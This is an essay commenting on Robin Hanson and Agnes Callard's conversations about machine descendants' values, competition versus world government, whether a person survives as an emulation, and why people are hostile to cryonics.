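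Callard's pill example is the closest she comes to the question about machine minds. An engineer who edits a mind's values is in effect giving it a pill, even if the new values are better. By her standard, the mind did none of the changing itself, whether the engineer wanted to prevent drift or speed it up. Callard didn't draw this conclusion. Her standard also doesn't show that editing is wrong, since a pill might be the quickest way to cure a cruel desire.

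Studying cultural evolution changed Hanson's values in a way that matters for his forecasts. He came to think that many familiar packages of values may decline because they aren't adaptive enough. He now cares more about adaptiveness and is much less libertarian, since past adaptive cultures weren't very libertarian. Callard asked whether he had come to value adaptiveness more or had only noticed that it conflicted with his other values. He said he had probably assumed that what he valued was adaptive anyway, and they agreed that people take some of their values for granted until something threatens them.

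Callard then applied this to AI, in her most direct recent statement on the subject. When Hanson mentioned people who are repulsed by non-human AIs, she said they might think that "those of us who aren't repulsed by AI" take humanity for granted and don't see how fragile it is. She didn't say they were right, and she counted herself among those who aren't repulsed.

She also thought her account could help people who disagree about this. Someone who merely wants consistent values has no reason to care more about humanity unless indifference to it conflicts with something else they want, but someone who suspects they have undervalued humanity can try to appreciate it better. Extended to machine descendants, this suggests teaching them what we love instead of locking it in. They would need patience, because an em running at a thousand times human speed would live through almost three years while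 a human spent one day explaining.

### Competition and world government

Even if people could choose each machine mind's values, they couldn't control the values of machine minds as a group, because the minds that compete best will multiply. Millidge said that if a single AI takes over, getting its values right is more or less all that matters. He contrasted this with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete, and cited *The Age of Em* as one description of it. Hanson expects something like AI polytheism because he doubts that any one project will get far ahead of the others.

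In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive such competition even after engineers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to have the values its builders intend. One reader thought it about 80% likely that defence would be easier than attack in space, which would let slower-growing civilisations keep what they have. The reader therefore estimated that doing nothing about ruthless competitors would lose about 20% of the future's value.

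David Duvenaud, the guest on Hanson and Callard's episode *AI Risk*, has since argued that AI able to do all human work could gradually take power away from people even if it is aligned. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he compared this to how kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

In *Future Generations*, Hanson described a choice between competition and governance. Competition might remove things we value, perhaps even consciousness, a possibility he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It could also waste enormous resources if everyone raced to grab unowned parts of space. A world government could prevent this, but nothing would keep it in check, because it would have no rivals to fall behind if it governed badly. It might become a "big bloated parasite" that limits speech, innovation and growth. He recommended moving slowly towards world governance and testing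 each step.

Callard said they couldn't easily create a world government anyway. Hanson replied that we already have about half of one, because the world's elites now form a single community that decides what is respectable. He said these elites settled on a strategy early in the pandemic and nearly every country followed it. He said no country allowed the alternatives he wanted to explore, such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. That was an exaggeration, since Britain approved a COVID-19 challenge trial in February 2021. He sees the same uniformity in the regulation of nuclear power and telecommunications.

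Callard objected that the uniformity looked like a product of competition. She argued that people who favour competition tend to favour open borders and global exchange, so everyone ends up competing for places at the same top schools. "There aren't two paths, is my point," she said. In her view, competition leads to coordination and entrenches the status quo, and the important question is how to build a kind of competition that doesn't.

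Hanson conceded most of this. He agreed that competition for status within one society pushes everyone towards the same things, and said he wanted competition between separate societies. Distance and language used to keep societies apart. Callard pointed out that keeping them apart now would take heavy regulation, and that anyone who wanted real cultural competition with China shouldn't be too friendly to the Chinese. Hanson agreed, and compared this to the paradox that war is terrible but has been one of the main drivers of cultural evolution. He said he had no solution, but maintained that people still have some choice, for example over whether to give the United Nations more power. He accepted that elites might keep coordinating regardless.

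Callard overstates her case when she says that competition results in coordination and "not innovation". Firms that hire from the same few universities still invent things. But her objection fits Hanson's em economy surprisingly well, though neither of them raised this point. He expects employers there to copy only the best workers until about 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. This fierce competition would leave most of the work to copies of very few people, many of whom had presumably succeeded by the same standards.

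Hanson answered her question by proposing to look for forms of government with more internal competition. He mentioned a proposal of his own, presumably futarchy, which he sums up as "Vote Values, Bet Beliefs". Voters would decide what they want, and betting markets would estimate which policies would achieve it. The bets would penalize elites for being wrong about facts but wouldn't stop voters everywhere from coming to want the same things.

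By late 2025 Hanson was describing such a convergence himself. In Minds Almost Meeting's *The Clash of Culture*, he and Callard discussed Olivier Roy's book *The Crisis of Culture*, which she read as claiming that culture is coming to an end. Hanson thought that a world culture was replacing national ones, much as France had absorbed its peasant cultures. No central body is pushing it, but he considered it "pretty impossible to reverse", because people won't stop trading, travelling and talking. Callard had recently had dinner with a group in Canada and felt she had already met the same people in Barcelona and London. This supports her view that coordination can happen without a world government, but it gives less support to her claim that competition is the cause, since trade, travel and talk could produce much of the same effect.

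Callard's friends had told her that online subcultures still have symbols that outsiders can't understand, so she gave ChatGPT some of these symbols, and it explained them all. She concluded that AI is one more force that makes it impossible for a truly local culture to grow.

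## Whether a person can hope to survive as an em

Hanson expects ems to inherit the world, and he has signed up for cryonics because he hopes to wake up as one. Whether that em would be Hanson is a separate question from whether coming back this way is reasonable to hope for. Someone who is sure the em would be them might still find the odds too poor or the life too bleak. Others might be glad to leave a copy behind even if they doubt it would be them.

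### The transporter

In *Future Generations*, Hanson and Callard discuss the *Star Trek* transporter, a case that philosophy teachers put to their students. The transporter records where all of a traveller's atoms are, sends that information down to a planet, arranges new atoms in the same form and throws the old ones away. Hanson had heard from a teacher that people who imagine they are about to step in split about evenly on whether the person who comes out will be them, while people who imagine they have just stepped out all say that the person who went in was them.

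These are one teacher's impressions, shared in conversation, but the even split is believable. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that included a similar case, 35% favoured the view that the traveller survives and 40% that the traveller dies.

The difference made sense to Callard, because "the backward-looking perspective has a lot more knowledge". She didn't say what the knowledge is. The traveller does learn that the machine works, but that can't justify a unanimous yes. Suppose that before stepping in, I give a 20% chance to a botched copy, 30% to a perfect copy who is somebody else, and 50% to surviving. If the traveller who walks out is a perfect copy, I can rule out a botched one, and the chance that I survived rises to 62.5%. It goes no higher, because a perfect copy who was somebody else would have all my memories and would also say yes.

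At the end of the episode, Callard asked whether Hanson's strategy for getting people to accept strange descendants was to have them watch one traveller after another say no beforehand and yes afterwards, until they agreed that they would survive the trip too. "Yeah!" he said. She asked whether he really predicted that it would work, and he said a lot depended on how different the descendants were. When Callard pointed out that people had seen the transporter work only for others, Hanson strengthened the objection by adding that the earlier travellers might all have gone to a garden, while you are going to "a metal planet".

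Hanson was talking about attitudes to descendants, and neither he nor Callard applied the case to becoming an em, which it fits even better. The *Star Trek* traveller gets a new body of the same kind, while an em is only the pattern of a brain running on a computer. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about the survey, notes that philosophers who think people survive teleportation also tend to think they survive uploading, but that the correlations are weak. Some people would evidently accept teleportation but not uploading.

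### Caplan's objection

Hanson thinks a person can survive as an em. In *Philosophy Kills*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a person is made of the signals their brain cells send each other. The body keeps replacing the matter in those cells without anyone noticing, and if all the signals stopped and then restarted, the person would still feel like the same person. He therefore sees no reason for the person to care if someone moved the information to new parts that exchanged the same signals.

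This shows that the em would notice nothing wrong, but neither would a stranger with Hanson's memories, so the argument has the same gap as the traveller's answer of yes. Copying makes the gap easier to see. Hanson says that if someone put his information into two sets of parts, each would feel like him. But one could die while the other lived, so they can't both be him in the ordinary sense.

Hanson seems willing to give up the ordinary sense of survival. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan describes a conversation with him in Bet On It's *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*. Caplan told him that an upload would be "merely a simulation", and asked whether he would still be alive if somebody made one and then blew off his biological head with a shotgun. "I'd say that I just got smaller," Hanson replied. He added that it depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan asked why he didn't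 define himself as his Y chromosome or his writings, which would save him the cost of cryonics. Hanson said there are limits to what a person can choose to identify with. That may be true, but he then needs a reason why he can identify with the em but not with his writings. His reason in *Philosophy Kills* is that the em would feel, as he does.

Caplan doubts this as well. The shotgun case would trouble many people even if the em were fully conscious, since a man would still be dead. In a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan also asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious at all. He complained that Hanson claims to set aside the philosophy of mind but tacitly assumes that ems are as human as anyone. He thought a truly agnostic author would have given about half the book to the lives of biological humans, while Hanson gave them about 2%. Hanson replied that very little happens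 to biological humans during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, since in Hanson's scenario they become fabulously rich almost overnight.

In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson mocked the idea that only creatures built from atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen) can be conscious or matter morally. This is funny but a little unfair, because a person can doubt that a model of a brain is conscious without caring which atoms the model runs on. But Caplan only asks his question and doesn't say what a brain has that an accurate emulation of it would lack.

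Callard doesn't argue that ems would lack consciousness or that they wouldn't be persons. In *Future Generations* she counts AIs and emulations among our descendants, whereas Caplan wrote in another piece for Econlib that he and almost everyone else reserve the word for biological humans. She also doesn't say that an em of Hanson wouldn't be Hanson. In Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen asked her about Derek Parfit's suggestion that people who believed less in a continuous self would fear death less. She said she didn't know which theory of personal identity to adopt, but that if ethics had to decide, she would choose one that made death worth fearing and also let people see that their lives have more value than "just biological life".

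Her test doesn't clearly favour either economist. On Hanson's view, a person's value lies in something other than biology, as she wants, but he also thinks a shotgun would only make him smaller, so he has little reason to fear being shot.

### Hanson's plan to come back

Hanson and Callard take up the second question in *Cryonics*. Hanson described cryonics as a pause for patients whom today's medicine can't save. Cooling stops nearly all the chemical reactions in the body, and the patient waits, perhaps for centuries, for better medicine. He said most customers imagine returning in a familiar human body. He hopes to return as an em because he thinks that will be possible sooner, since it requires saving only the brain structure that an emulation needs. Returning sooner matters because the organization looking after him is more likely to fail the longer he waits.

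Whether cryonics is a good bet for Hanson depends heavily on whether the em would be him. Caplan made this argument on Econlib in 2010, after the New York Times Magazine profiled Hanson and his wife, Peggy, who is hostile to the plan. Caplan wrote that Hanson was right and Peggy was wrong if cryonics gave him a 5% chance of ten more healthy years, but that it was an undue burden on his family if it gave him a 5% chance of a mere simulation and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving the flesh-and-blood man. In expectation, a 5% chance of ten more years is worth six months, while a one-in-a-million chance is worth about five minutes.

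Hanson's forecast gives another reason for caution, which he and Callard didn't discuss. Employers in the em economy want copies of the very best workers, and a mind from centuries earlier may have little to sell them. Hanson would then have to rely on savings or goodwill, though a retired em that ran slowly would cost almost nothing to keep. He would also have to want such a long life. Callard told Cowen that a person could get through a hundred years by moving from one fascinating thing to the next, but anyone who lived for thousands would need to care about things of eternal significance. A working em might reach a thousand subjective years before the em era ended.

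But most people who dislike cryonics don't base their view on calculations like these. In *Tyler on Cryonics*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he could respect people who thought it had too little chance of working, but that most other reactions seemed "just bizarre". He told Callard that when people are given a description of cryonics in a survey, well over 1% say it could work for them and sounds sensible. One percent of American adults would be more than two and a half million people, yet only about 4,000 people have ever signed up, after half a century of free publicity.

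Price, rather than hostility, could explain the gap. Answering yes to a survey is free, and Offsetting Behaviour (2010) gives price as the reason its writer hadn't signed up, though he would like a simulated version of himself to exist in a couple of centuries. Hanson mentioned that a similar number of people pay a similar amount to have their ashes thrown into space, which nobody much minds. An odd and expensive service may attract only a few thousand customers. Families' reactions are better evidence of hostility, because Hanson said that spouses object to someone trying not to die but don't object to the ashes.

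### Two ends of a continuum

Callard thought Hanson's description was "a bit of a bait and switch" because it began with pausing a patient until doctors had a cure and ended with a dead man coming back as a computer program. Hanson replied that these cases lie on a continuum. The pause can be longer or shorter, and the repair can be an artificial heart, limb or eye, or something larger.

Callard accepted the continuum but denied that it settled anything, since people might still be right to respond very differently to its two ends. Hanson wanted to find the point where the hostility starts. He said it starts well before his own plan, since customers who expect to keep their bodies also face plenty of it. Callard didn't think there was such a point. She asked him to imagine that doctors expected a cure for a fatal illness within five years and cooled patients under 30 until then. She said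 hardly anyone would mind, and Hanson agreed.

Callard is right about the logic. Small steps can add up to a large difference, as when water warms gradually from freezing to boiling. Hanson's account of the continuum also passes rather quickly over the brain. A patient receiving an artificial heart is still there throughout the operation, while an em starts from a scan, so the transporter question arises only for the em. Some supporters of cryonics also want to keep the two ends of the continuum separate. Biostasis' *Cryonics as something else* objects that Caplan and Hanson were arguing about mind uploading and identity, which have little to do with whether cryonics can work as medicine.

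### The missing relative

In earlier conversations, Callard had offered Hanson different guesses about why people are hostile to cryonics. She is "a bit hostile" to it herself, so she thought she should be able to find the source by introspection. In this episode she suggested that people want very badly not to die and have worked all their lives to give up that wish. Someone whose loved one goes missing might search for a year, find no body and finally accept that the person is dead. If a friend then suggested one more place to look, the searcher might well be angry, because the friend is tempting them back into a hope they worked hard to abandon.

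This would explain why age matters so much. People have reconciled themselves to dying at 80 or 90 but not at 30, so a cure for a young patient doesn't make them reconsider a death they had accepted. Linden similarly observes in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death* that most people object only to untimely death.

Hanson objected that people were projecting ideas about ageing and immortality onto cryonics, which he said was only a pause. He compared this to refusing to go to college because some graduates think they know everything. Callard agreed that this would be a poor reason to reject cryonics, but said she was diagnosing the emotion rather than justifying it.

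Callard predicted that if a cryonics patient came back and was fine, people would resist for a while and then change their minds. She thought even a third-hand rumour might be enough to persuade them. In her diagnosis, people can't bear to hope again with no evidence at all, and so far nobody can say that cryonics worked for them.

### Hanson's counterexamples

Hanson first asked why, if people protect themselves from hoping to live past 80, they spend so much trying to keep 80-year-olds alive, often for little benefit. Callard said that a family who had given up a missing relative might still spend a lot on rituals of remembrance. This answer is too convenient, because it lets her theory explain both spending and refusing to spend. Her better answer was that a doctor who treats an 80-year-old's cancer offers to cure that cancer, and the patient still has to accept dying of something. Doctors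 have learned to help old people without raising the hope that they might escape old age, whereas cryonics raises that hope.

The reaction to the new weight-loss drugs turned out to support Callard's theory. Hanson said the theory predicted great hostility to them, since people had moralised dieting and told themselves there was no easy way. Callard said there had been hostility. She knew people who desperately wanted to believe in the drugs but didn't take them for a year. Opinion then shifted because the drugs visibly work.

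Education seemed harder to explain, because nobody can show a child in advance how satisfying a life of learning is. Callard replied that people think they see educated adults all around them. As a follower of Socrates, she suspects they are mistaken about how much anyone knows, but her theory depends only on what they believe. Hanson countered that people see only the social recognition that comes with learning, and that society could just as well declare that cryonics patients will be revived. Callard said people would need to believe that somebody had already been revived.

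Callard had most trouble with religion. Many believers accept salvation in an afterlife without having met anyone who has come back from one, and she conceded that this was "the big counter example". She pointed out that some unbelievers do resent religion for the reason she gives, because it offers a protector they have long wished for and stopped expecting. She added that religions needed a couple of thousand years to build a culture that supports the belief, but Hanson answered that most got going much faster. Callard may have conceded too much, since Christianity began with reports that one man had returned from the dead, which is the kind of rumour she says would be enough.

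Callard's own dislike of meditation is a worse problem for her prediction. During the conversation she realised that she dislikes it because it promises inner peace, which at 48 she had accepted she would never have. By her own account, many people say they have found inner peace, and many others believe them. If that testimony hasn't softened her, one revived patient might not soften everybody else.

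An em's claim to be Hanson would be especially doubtful evidence that he had survived. A man who came back in his own body would settle most arguments, but an em would be in the same position as the traveller who steps out of the transporter, and Caplan would presumably still call it a simulation. Public opinion might change anyway, as Callard predicts, without anyone having learned whether Hanson had survived.

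### The enemies of aspiration

Her account also leaves out that a wife may be hostile because her husband is planning a future without her, whatever she feels about her own death. Hanson suggested that people would accept cryonics more readily if families signed up together. Callard disagreed, and compared such a family to a ruling dynasty that clings to power while everyone else resents it. That might explain why outsiders would resent the family, but Hanson's evidence concerns spouses, who in this case would have signed up too.

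When Callard said her aversion to meditation belonged to a pattern that should have a name, Hanson told her he had been thinking of "the enemies of aspiration". He said that people have deep hopes they could naturally aspire to, but that they and their culture crush those hopes for fear of where they might lead. Callard's book defines aspiring more strictly, as coming to hold a new value, so wanting to go on living would not count, because someone who wants that already values life. She did not object to Hanson's looser use and agreed that the hostility is "an anti-aspirational move".

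Callard didn't conclude that people should stop making it. She said that if people set off in too many directions they might get nowhere, so they may have to crush some aspirations to make room for others. They may also judge which aspirations are good for other people, and be hardest on those that seem to benefit only the person who has them. She thought cryonics looks like one of those in the world as it is now.
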